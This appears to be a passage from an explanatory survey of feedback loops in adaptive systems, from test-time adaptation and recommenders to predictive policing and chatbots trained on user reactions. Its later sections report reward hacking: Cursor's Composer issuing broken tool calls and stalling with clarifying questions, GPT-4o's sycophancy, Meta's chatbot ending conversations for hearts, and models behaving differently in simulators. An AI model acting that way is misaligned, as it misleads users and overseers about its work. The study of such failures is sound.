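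In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tracked individual collapses and found that, as the classifier began to give every image the same label, the size of its updates suddenly jumped and then fell almost to zero. Their method, SAR, skips the images with the most uncertain predictions, many of which cause large updates, and steers the network towards weights that a bad update harms less. SAR also treats extremely low average entropy, which Tent aims for, as a sign of collapse and restores the original weights. On a mixture of fifteen kinds of severe image corruption, SAR scored 57.1% with one type of network, while Tent scored 16.5% and the unadapted classifier 29.9%.

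*The Entropy Enigma* explains why accuracy rises before it falls. Press and colleagues tracked where the network places images in its internal space, in which similar images lie close together. At first, entropy minimisation gathers the new images into tighter clusters that stay near the training images of the same class, and accuracy rises. Later the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the training images. The part of the network that assigns labels learned from those training images, so it becomes less reliable as the clusters drift. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling, so it could not indicate which phase a classifier was in.

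### Why simply starting over worked so well

Early tests were too short to expose many of these failures. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually fades into another, at three levels of difficulty. They counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted classifier, a broader definition than giving every image the same answer. On the medium-difficulty streams, accuracy was 17.3% for the unadapted classifier, 7.7% for CoTTA and 1.4% for Tent.

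The best method, RDumb, scored 38.9%. It minimises entropy on selected images and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The next best method, EATA, scored 35.4%. Instead of resetting the weights, it penalises large changes from their original values. With another type of network, EATA scored lower than the unadapted classifier, while RDumb still scored higher.

Resetting discards everything the classifier has learned during adaptation, yet it rivals several elaborate methods because these classifiers adapt quickly and decay slowly. In the *RDumb* tests, the underlying method reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so each reset lowered accuracy only briefly and removed all the accumulated error. The exact schedule mattered little, with accuracy between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps. Penalties like EATA's, by contrast, act all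 the time, so they also slow useful adaptation.

Later work has mostly tried to choose better moments to reset. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that resets on a fixed schedule may discard useful learning or come after the collapse. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) resets when erasing small parts of an image starts to change the prediction's entropy sharply. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead extends SAR with penalties that keep the network's internal features from collapsing.

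In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) measure how heavily each batch of predictions concentrates on a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, their system resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the excess is large. On the hardest *RDumb* streams, this achieved 22.2% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for the same base method with fixed resets and 1.3% for the unadapted classifier. Unnecessary resets did little harm, and a more sensitive trigger improved the results even though it caused more of them.

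Their reruns of other methods suggest that the underlying problem remains. SAR beat the unadapted classifier at all three levels of difficulty, but only barely on the hardest streams, where it scored 2.0%. REM, a 2025 method that Lim and colleagues tested on a stronger network, scored 66.2% on the easy streams, against 54.9% without adaptation. On the hardest streams it scored 11.0%, below the same network's 14.8% without adaptation.

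In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler change, freezing the teacher's weights, prevents collapse in their tests. In CoTTA, each update sets the teacher's weights to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's current ones. The original weights make up about 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher's labels come almost entirely from past versions of the student, including their mistakes.

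They compared the two teachers using CoTTA's training loss without its other safeguards. Over one pass through ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.3% with the moving teacher and 28.8% with the frozen one. Over twenty passes, it averaged 7.9% and 31.3%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't affect its later labels. But in a test of the full CoTTA method, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly than usual beat the frozen one over twenty passes, then fell far below it when Sójka and colleagues extended the stream to a hundred.

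## What happens when a system's own choices decide which data come back?

A classifier that adapts to fog or dust still receives every picture its camera takes. Many other systems get data only on the cases they choose. A bank, for instance, finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Its labels are selective, with none for the applicants it rejected. Even if every label is correct, the bank's records can mislead a model trained on them, because earlier versions of that model decided which applicants to include.

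With selective labels, retraining corrects scores that are too high but not scores that are too low. If the bank's model overestimates how reliably taxi drivers repay, the bank lends to them, some default, and retraining lowers their scores. If the model underestimates it, the bank turns taxi drivers away and never gets the repayment data that would reveal the mistake. Pinto and Gupta's robot had the same limitation, since it might never have tried a good grip that its network rated too low.

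### Separating preference from exposure

A user can click on an item only if the recommender shows it and the user notices it. A click log therefore reflects both preference and exposure, and a missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item.

Suppose users notice item A in 80% of showings, because it usually sits at the top of the page, and item B in only 20%. If A gets 40 clicks per hundred showings and B gets 15, B appeals more to the people who notice it, since 15 of 20 click on it, compared with 40 of 80 for A. Dividing each item's clicks by its chance of being noticed corrects for the difference in visibility, giving A a score of 40 / 0.8 = 50 and B a score of 15 / 0.2 = 75. A recommender that ranked items by raw clicks would keep A at the top, where it would go on collecting clicks.

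Statisticians call the method inverse propensity weighting. Each click on B counts as five, to make up for the four in five showings that nobody noticed. The method depends on an estimate of how often people notice each item, and a wrong estimate can change the result. If users actually notice B in 30% of showings, its score drops to 50 and the two items tie. The weights also magnify random variation in clicks. One extra click raises A's score by 1.25 and B's by 5, and for an item that users notice in 1% of showings, one click adds 100 points.

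The correction fails completely for an item that nobody could have seen, because it would divide zero clicks by a zero chance of being seen. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, point out that a zero chance is common in practice, since many recommenders never show a user the same item twice. After the first showing, the chance of another is zero, so the weight would be infinite.

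One correction method weights each response by how likely the recommender was to show that item to that user at that time, which can be calculated from the system's records. When the chance was zero, the method uses data from times when it was above zero. This works only if users respond to an item the same way whenever they see it. In a test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, the method reduced the average squared error in predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for an earlier correction. But in most of the other tests, a model trained on randomly chosen items was still more accurate.

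### What repeated retraining did in simulation

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated recommenders that retrain without a correction. Each simulated world had 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrived, and each user chose one item they had not chosen before, based on how much they expected to like it and where it ranked in their recommendations. An item ranked tenth had about 16% of the pull it would have had if ranked first.

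The researchers tested four ordinary recommenders. One ranked items by overall popularity, one matched item descriptions to the user's profile, one used the choices of the user's friends, and one used patterns in all users' past choices. The experiment also included a random recommender and an ideal one, which ranked items by how much the user would truly like them. In one version, the recommenders trained once after 50 steps and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they trained after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

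To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender identified as most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items, five of them in common, their overlap is 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

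When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. This excess grew with each cycle, and users did not get correspondingly better items. When the researchers paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender had the largest effect and the one based on item descriptions had the smallest.

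Krauth and colleagues give an example with a film recommender. One user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender starts by showing both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It therefore shows them more dramas, which they also like, and infers that they have the same taste. Both users rate honestly, but the system never collects the ratings that would tell them apart.

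In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the users who got less enjoyment than the ideal recommender would have given them tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. The researchers suggest that people with unusual tastes are especially at risk, because a model that describes everyone with a few numbers fits them poorly. The simulation may also understate the harm, because it values ten equally enjoyable films the same whether they are similar or different.

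Selective labels can also hide the problem from anyone who tests a recommender on old data. Held-out clicks come from users who saw the old system's recommendations, so the test favours new systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose public data sets many researchers use. The site recommends films using patterns in users' ratings, so recommenders that work the same way will probably do well on its data.

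Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran each recommender 400 times instead of ten. Their numbers differed somewhat, but repeated retraining again made users much more alike than a single training did. This makes a programming error or an unlucky run an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence about real platforms, because the new version kept the original assumptions about how people choose, including that their tastes stay fixed whatever the system shows them. (Some systems can also change what users want.)

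### When loops do not make users more alike

Retraining a recommender many times instead of once changes the feedback loop, but it also gives the recommender more data and lets it recommend newer items. To isolate the loop's effect, Krauth and colleagues compared two recommenders that both retrained at every step. One learned from users' responses to its own recommendations, and the other from their responses to randomly chosen items.

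In Krauth and colleagues' simulation based on MovieLens ratings, users' lists became more alike when the recommender learned from its own recommendations than when it learned from random items. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, learning from random items made them more alike. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Krauth and colleagues measured overlap in what the system recommended, while Chaney and colleagues measured overlap in what users chose. But the second result shows that users can become too alike even without a feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can sometimes matter more than the loop.

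Later simulations used records of real purchases and distinguished between the variety in each person's shopping and the variety in what all shoppers buy combined. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose four shoppers each buy one product three times and another once, and no two shoppers have a product in common. A recommender then persuades all four to buy the same four products, once each. Each shopper now buys four different products instead of two, but the shop sells only four different products instead of eight.

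In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. They simulated two years of shopping, retrained the recommenders every month, and varied the adoption rate, which is the share of purchases made from the recommendations. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when a few products dominate.

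As the adoption rate rose from zero to 100%, individual shoppers' purchases became more evenly spread, with Gini coefficients falling by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. Purchases across all shoppers, however, became more concentrated for most recommenders. The overlap between shoppers' purchases rose by 110% with LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular products, and fell by 33% with NeuMF. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in the comparison, so a recommender can be accurate without making its users more alike.

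In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues qualified the finding about individuals. They simulated eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. At the end of the simulation, people who followed more recommendations usually had more varied habits than people who followed fewer. Recommendations raised the starting level of variety, but however often people followed them, each person's choices became less varied from month to month, with every recommender and in both data sets.

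This decline is hard to attribute to the recommenders alone, because it also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. The simulated users' own habits probably explain much of it. When the users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from things they had bought or played before and another 40% from what was popular with everyone.

The effect also depended on the data set. In the Amazon data, several recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users as adoption went from zero to 100%. In the Last.fm data, where 366 listeners had more than 9,000 artists to choose from, the largest increase was about 15%.

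Field experiments on real platforms support parts of these findings. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, a 2018 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer found that recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but reduced variety across all customers, as in the simulation. They also cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. Such experiments typically compare people who get recommendations with people who don't, over a fairly short period. They can measure how recommendations change choices, but not what happens when a system retrains on those choices many times, so the evidence for that effect still comes mainly from simulations.

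### Patrols that find crime where they look

Some police departments have used software that predicts where crime will occur and helps decide where to send officers. The software learns partly from crimes that officers discover on patrol, and they can discover crimes only in the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two districts.

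Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the district that matches its colour and put the ball back. A district's chance of getting the patrol is therefore its share of the balls. If the patrol discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, which raises that district's chance of getting the next patrol, and so of having more crime recorded.

If a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either district, the best estimate is an even split, but the urn settles on a random split that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with at least 90% of the patrols. Starting with more balls makes extreme splits less likely. With ten of each colour, the chance of a split more lopsided than 70 to 30 is about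 6.5%.

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 11% of visits to district A and 10% of visits to district B. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* proves that all patrols eventually go to A. The table shows why.

| A's share of patrols | A's share of newly recorded crimes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

In the first row, for example, A adds 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 balls per day on average and B adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050, so A gets 52.4% of the new balls. A's discovery rate is also 52.4% of the two rates combined, and a system that sent patrols in proportion to crime would stop at that share. But each increase in A's share of patrols also increases its share of new records. A's share of the new balls is always slightly higher than its share of the existing ones, so its overall share keeps rising until it reaches 100%.

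With rates this close, the process is extremely slow. If the urn follows its average path, A's share rises from 50% to 90% only after the number of balls for B has grown about 3.5 billion times. If A's rate were double B's, a ninefold increase would be enough. For nearly equal districts, early luck therefore matters much more than the eventual limit. Software that always chose the district with the most recorded crime would go wrong much faster. If B started with 11 recorded crimes and A with 10, every patrol would go to B from the first day, and the records would never show A's higher rate.

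Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues find that such reports reduce the runaway effect but do not eliminate it. If residents of each district report crimes at a tenth of the rate at which a daily patrol would discover them, A's share of patrols settles at about 63%, far below 100% but well above 52.4%.

Their correction changes the records that go into the prediction software and leaves the software unchanged. One way to do this in the urn is to add a ball for each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, its discoveries add a ball one time in ten, and B's add one nine times in ten. On average, A then adds 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099 balls per day and B adds 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090. This ratio of 11 to 10 is the same for any split of patrols,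 so the urn moves towards the true rates.

Like the correction for clicks, this gives less weight to records that the system was more likely to collect. It also has the same limitation, because a district that gets no patrols produces no discoveries to weight.

### Random exploration

The simplest way to get the missing labels is to make some choices at random. If a bank approves a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, it can find out how many repay. Random choices also give every option some chance of selection, which the weighting methods need.

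How the system uses the new data matters too. Suppose the police choose the district by coin toss for 10% of patrols and by drawing from the urn for the rest, still adding a ball for every discovery. With discovery rates of 11% and 10%, A's share of patrols now settles at about 68% instead of 100%. Some bias remains because most of the records still come from patrols assigned by the urn. It would disappear if the police estimated the crime rates from the random patrols alone, or weighted all the records.

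Exploration requires a system to make some choices that it predicts will be worse. Krauth and colleagues note that a recommender could escape the feedback loop by recommending everything at random, but users would find the results unacceptable. A few odd film suggestions do little harm. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring, lending and parole as other decisions with selective labels, and a random choice in lending or parole could lead to a default or a new crime.

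### A tutor that sets work too easy to reveal its mistake

Random exploration fills gaps in the data, but it doesn't help much when the new labels contain the same error as the old ones. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulated a tutoring system with this problem. The tutor estimates each student's ability, sets a question at that level, grades the answer and updates the estimate. Students learn most when a question's difficulty matches their true ability.

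The simulation had 10,000 students, 20% of whom wrote in non-standard English. These students started with the same range of abilities as the others, but the grader marked 5% of their correct answers as wrong. The tutor therefore underrated them and gave them easier questions.

The student's results on the easier questions may not be good enough to expose the error. When the tutor sets a question at a student's estimated level, it predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer. Suppose the question is actually 0.15 points too easy, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this model, the student then answers correctly 52.6% of the time, but the grader rejects 5% of those correct answers. That leaves 50% marked correct, which matches the tutor's prediction. The estimate therefore doesn't change, and the student learns at only 46% of the full rate.

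This calculation leaves out chance. In the full simulation, the estimates fluctuated and lagged behind the students' ability as they learned. Over 100 questions, the tutor underrated the affected students by an average of 0.047 points more than the others. The affected students finished with an average ability of 0.884, compared with 0.922 for the others. The tutor's final estimates were lower for both groups, at 0.593 for the affected students and 0.682 for the others, so most of the underrating came from the general lag and not from the faulty grading.

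Kamalov and colleagues then had the tutor pick a random difficulty for 10% of questions. The gap in how much the two groups learned barely changed, falling from 0.038 to 0.035. The same faulty grader scored the answers to the random questions, and many of those questions were far too easy or too hard to teach the student anything.

Targeted questions worked much better. If a student's estimate stayed well below that of comparable students for five questions in a row, the tutor set a question slightly above the estimate. If the grader accepted the answer, the tutor raised the estimate at least to the level of that question. This reduced the gap to 0.003. Students in the other group also did better, finishing at 0.975 instead of 0.922, so some of the benefit came from fixing an estimate that adjusted too slowly for everyone. The targeted questions also depended on the faulty grader. When it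 rejected 30% of the affected group's correct answers, a gap of 0.089 remained, compared with 0.306 without the targeted questions.

The 5% error rate comes from a small test of three language models as graders. One rejected two of 40 correct answers that Kamalov and colleagues had rewritten in non-standard English, although it had accepted the standard English versions of both. The other two rejected none. The harm also depended on how the tutor estimated ability. When a neural network made the estimates, the affected students learned as much as the others until the error rate exceeded about 10%. Even at lower rates, the tutor underestimated their ability and set them easier work.

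## What do chatbots and coding assistants learn from users' reactions?

Chatbots also get selective labels, but users do most of the selecting. Few people rate replies, and those who do tend to rate particular kinds of reply at particular moments. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have trained models on users' reactions and published accounts of the results.

### Meta's heart reactions

People who use Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to mark it with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested them on real users.

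They chose hearts partly because a heart is easy to interpret and partly because people who give them tend to come back. New users whose rate of giving hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, so they don't show that a chatbot built to collect hearts would keep more users.

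Training requires scores for replies that no user has seen yet. Han and colleagues therefore built a reward model, a separate model that predicts the chance that a user will give a reply a heart. They trained it on a million past replies, chosen so that a tenth had hearts. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model ranks the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

They then checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. For each version, they compared the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. So the score is good at predicting how users will react to an ordinary new version. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the score, so the check could not show whether it would still predict users'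 reactions to a version that was.

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the reward's weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version's reward also gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both scored by reward models trained on data from paid annotators. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

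| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many.

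The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. It also tended to give proper refusals low scores, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset this, but violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

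The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score comes from a model of annotators' preferences. Han and colleagues' case for using hearts is that annotators don't represent ordinary users, so some of the fall may reflect a difference in taste between users and annotators.

The aggressive version began to end conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model therefore treated approval of the whole conversation as approval of the farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

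Still, the goodbyes account for little of the gain. If they kept drawing hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% gain presumably came from the warmer tone, which is much less obviously a hack.

Han and colleagues had tested beforehand whether a reward model can learn from reactions to single replies, without comparing two replies to the same prompt. They took a public data set of paired replies, in which annotators had marked the better reply in each pair, and deleted one reply per pair at random. The model's accuracy at picking the better reply dropped by only 3%. But the random deletion gave every prompt the same chance of a good label. Users' heart reactions cluster around certain moments, such as farewells, so this test could not have revealed the problem.

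When the system adds the rewards together, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful reply. The researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they left this for future work and gave hearts a smaller weight instead. The version with the moderate weight didn't repeat its goodbyes, although its share of replies with "bye" nearly tripled.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

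OpenAI had a more serious problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that an update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest or useful answers. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It also brought in fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

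Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.15 higher. With one new signal, the frank answer still scores 0.05 higher overall, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher and training starts to favor flattering answers.

The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and chat, because none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs ratings, among other measures. OpenAI had also used those ratings to train the update, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

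Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch felt that this model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than these impressions, and later described that as the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

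In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult, because Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than heart reactions are.

In the longer account, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give testers' impressions more weight. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

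It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence on this point because its three versions differed only in how much weight they gave to users' reactions.

### Cursor's completion model and coding agent

After training on accepted and rejected suggestions, Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jackson and colleagues present this as a way to reduce distraction, and the figures support them. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new model would make 790 over the same work, and programmers would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

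Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, in repeated cycles. In each one, it collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model. The reactions are such a noisy signal that each update needs a very large batch. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

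In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. These gains are modest, but Cursor had already trained the model extensively in simulated coding environments.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which worked because Cursor discarded those examples. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call carries no penalty. Penalties for failed attempts make attempts less likely on similar tasks, and so make broken calls more likely. Once Cursor counted broken calls as failures, they scored −1 and a real attempt became the better choice.

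Composer's other trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured an edit over another question. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues caught the trend by monitoring that rate and changed the reward function to stabilise it, although they don't give the new formula.

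In Cursor's simplified version of the Tab reward, showing no suggestion also carries no penalty. The designers wanted this restraint. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still needs the fix if the agent does nothing. Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions because users tend to send heart reactions when a conversation ends.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports a problem with CursorBench too. Cursor trained the model with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code. The training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. A similar leak into Composer's data would make it harder to catch a bad update with the benchmark.

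### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. The risk is bigger because the model can exploit every part of the pipeline, from data collection to scoring. But while a model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

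Another weakness of simulators is that models can sometimes tell them from real environments, as Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The models then behave differently in the simulator and try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real use avoids that mismatch.

The argument works only if users dislike the fault, and the GPT-4o case is a clear counterexample. The users in the A/B test liked the new version, and their ratings had probably helped to produce the flattery in the first place. More of the same ratings would have rewarded more of it. (A system can also learn to influence how people react.)

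Real use exposed GPT-4o's fault within days, after offline tests had missed it. But people at OpenAI had to look at the feedback, decide what it meant and overrule the measure that had favoured the update. That took about two days after the rollout finished. A loop like Composer's, which can produce a new version every five hours, can complete nine updates in that time.

Cursor's own examples support the argument less than one might expect. Cursor found the excess of questions by monitoring the edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints from users. They don't explain how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls, but in that case the pipeline was discarding the examples that would have counted against the model.

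They also state openly that they assume the reward captures what users want. If it truly does, they write, then raising it leads to a better model by definition. But that assumption is in doubt, and "what users want" can mean what pleases them now or what they would approve of later. The two probably differ less in coding than in conversation. Bad code often causes an error soon after someone accepts it, and that person has to deal with the error, whereas users can give a thumbs-up to bad but flattering advice long before it does any damage.

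### Signals closer to the outcome

One way to narrow the gap is to learn from what happens after a click or a keypress. At Tencent, Dong and colleagues trained their completion model on the code that programmers finally left in place. Over five months, the acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7% inside the company and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users, so the model had not merely learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. Most of the training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples while the developers improved how they selected and cleaned the data, so the result doesn't show what many rounds of retraining would do.

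A model can raise its acceptance rate just by suggesting less, so Dong and colleagues go too far in calling their measures "un-gamifiable". But they also tracked the share of all code that came from the model, which would fall if it made too few suggestions, and that share rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. The model did become overly cautious when too many training examples had "no suggestion" as the right answer. The best mix at that scale was one such example for every ten that contained code.

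Code that a programmer keeps can also be a poor label. Dong and colleagues note that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix. A model trained on that code would learn the compromise as the correct answer. They expect this problem to matter more as the model improves, and they propose an automated check on the quality of the final code.

Intercom sells a customer support chatbot called Fin, which resolves two million queries a week, according to VentureBeat. The company trained its latest model with reinforcement learning based on whether real conversations ended in a resolution. Intercom reports that the resolution rate for one large gaming customer rose overnight from 68% to 75%, but this is a before-and-after comparison for a single customer that Intercom picked. Such a reward depends heavily on how a company counts resolutions. If it counted everyone who left without asking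 for a human, the bot would be rewarded when people gave up.

Online shops can measure purchases as well as clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and trains every day on a reward based on clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates raised the click rate, but this alone is weak evidence that the suggestions became more useful, because clicks were also the reward. In a thirty-day test of the whole system, orders rose by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week rose by 3.7%. Misleading suggestions are less likely to produce orders and return visits than clicks.

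Such systems still have selective labels. The assistant in *InitGen* (2026) suggests ways to start a conversation and retrains daily on users' behaviour. It receives click data only for suggestions that pass a later round of filtering and ranking, so its developers rely mainly on live tests.

### Learning from the next message

A heart or a keypress shows at most that something went well or badly, but the user's next message often shows why. For example, "I said YES or NO only" identifies both the mistake and the fix. Several methods from 2026 turn such messages into labels without requiring the user to rate anything.

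*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on both scores and corrections drawn from what follows each reply. A judge model rates the reply as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. A reply usually gets a negative score if the user has to ask the same thing again. If the user's next message contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates which words the same model would now favour. Training then makes the model more likely to use those words without the hint.

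To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all using the same AI agent. They counted the agent as adapted to a user once its first reply met that user's wishes in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions with votes and hints combined, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints carry more information than votes, but many messages contain no correction to extract.

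The advantage depended on users sharing one agent. When each user had a separate copy, adaptation took 15.0 sessions, almost the same as the 15.1 that two existing tools needed. Those tools store notes about the user and leave the model unchanged.

The users' wishes were also easy to satisfy superficially. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the test checked only that it was at least 100 tokens long. The teacher wanted friendly comments, which the test recognised by phrases such as "well done!" The student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, so the agent learned to leave out bold text and numbered lists. These results show that an agent can adapt quickly to what people ask for, whatever the merit of the request. (Other experiments have followed such learning over months.)

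Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the judge. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up as if it had been available from the start, and recalculates the probability of every token in the original reply. The score for each token is

log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and complains when the model replies "YES, water is wet". The model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it 6% when the complaint is included in its context. The comma's score is log(0.06/0.60) = −2.3, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50% to 55%, its score is about +0.1, so training makes it slightly more likely, and the model learns to give the same answer and stop there.

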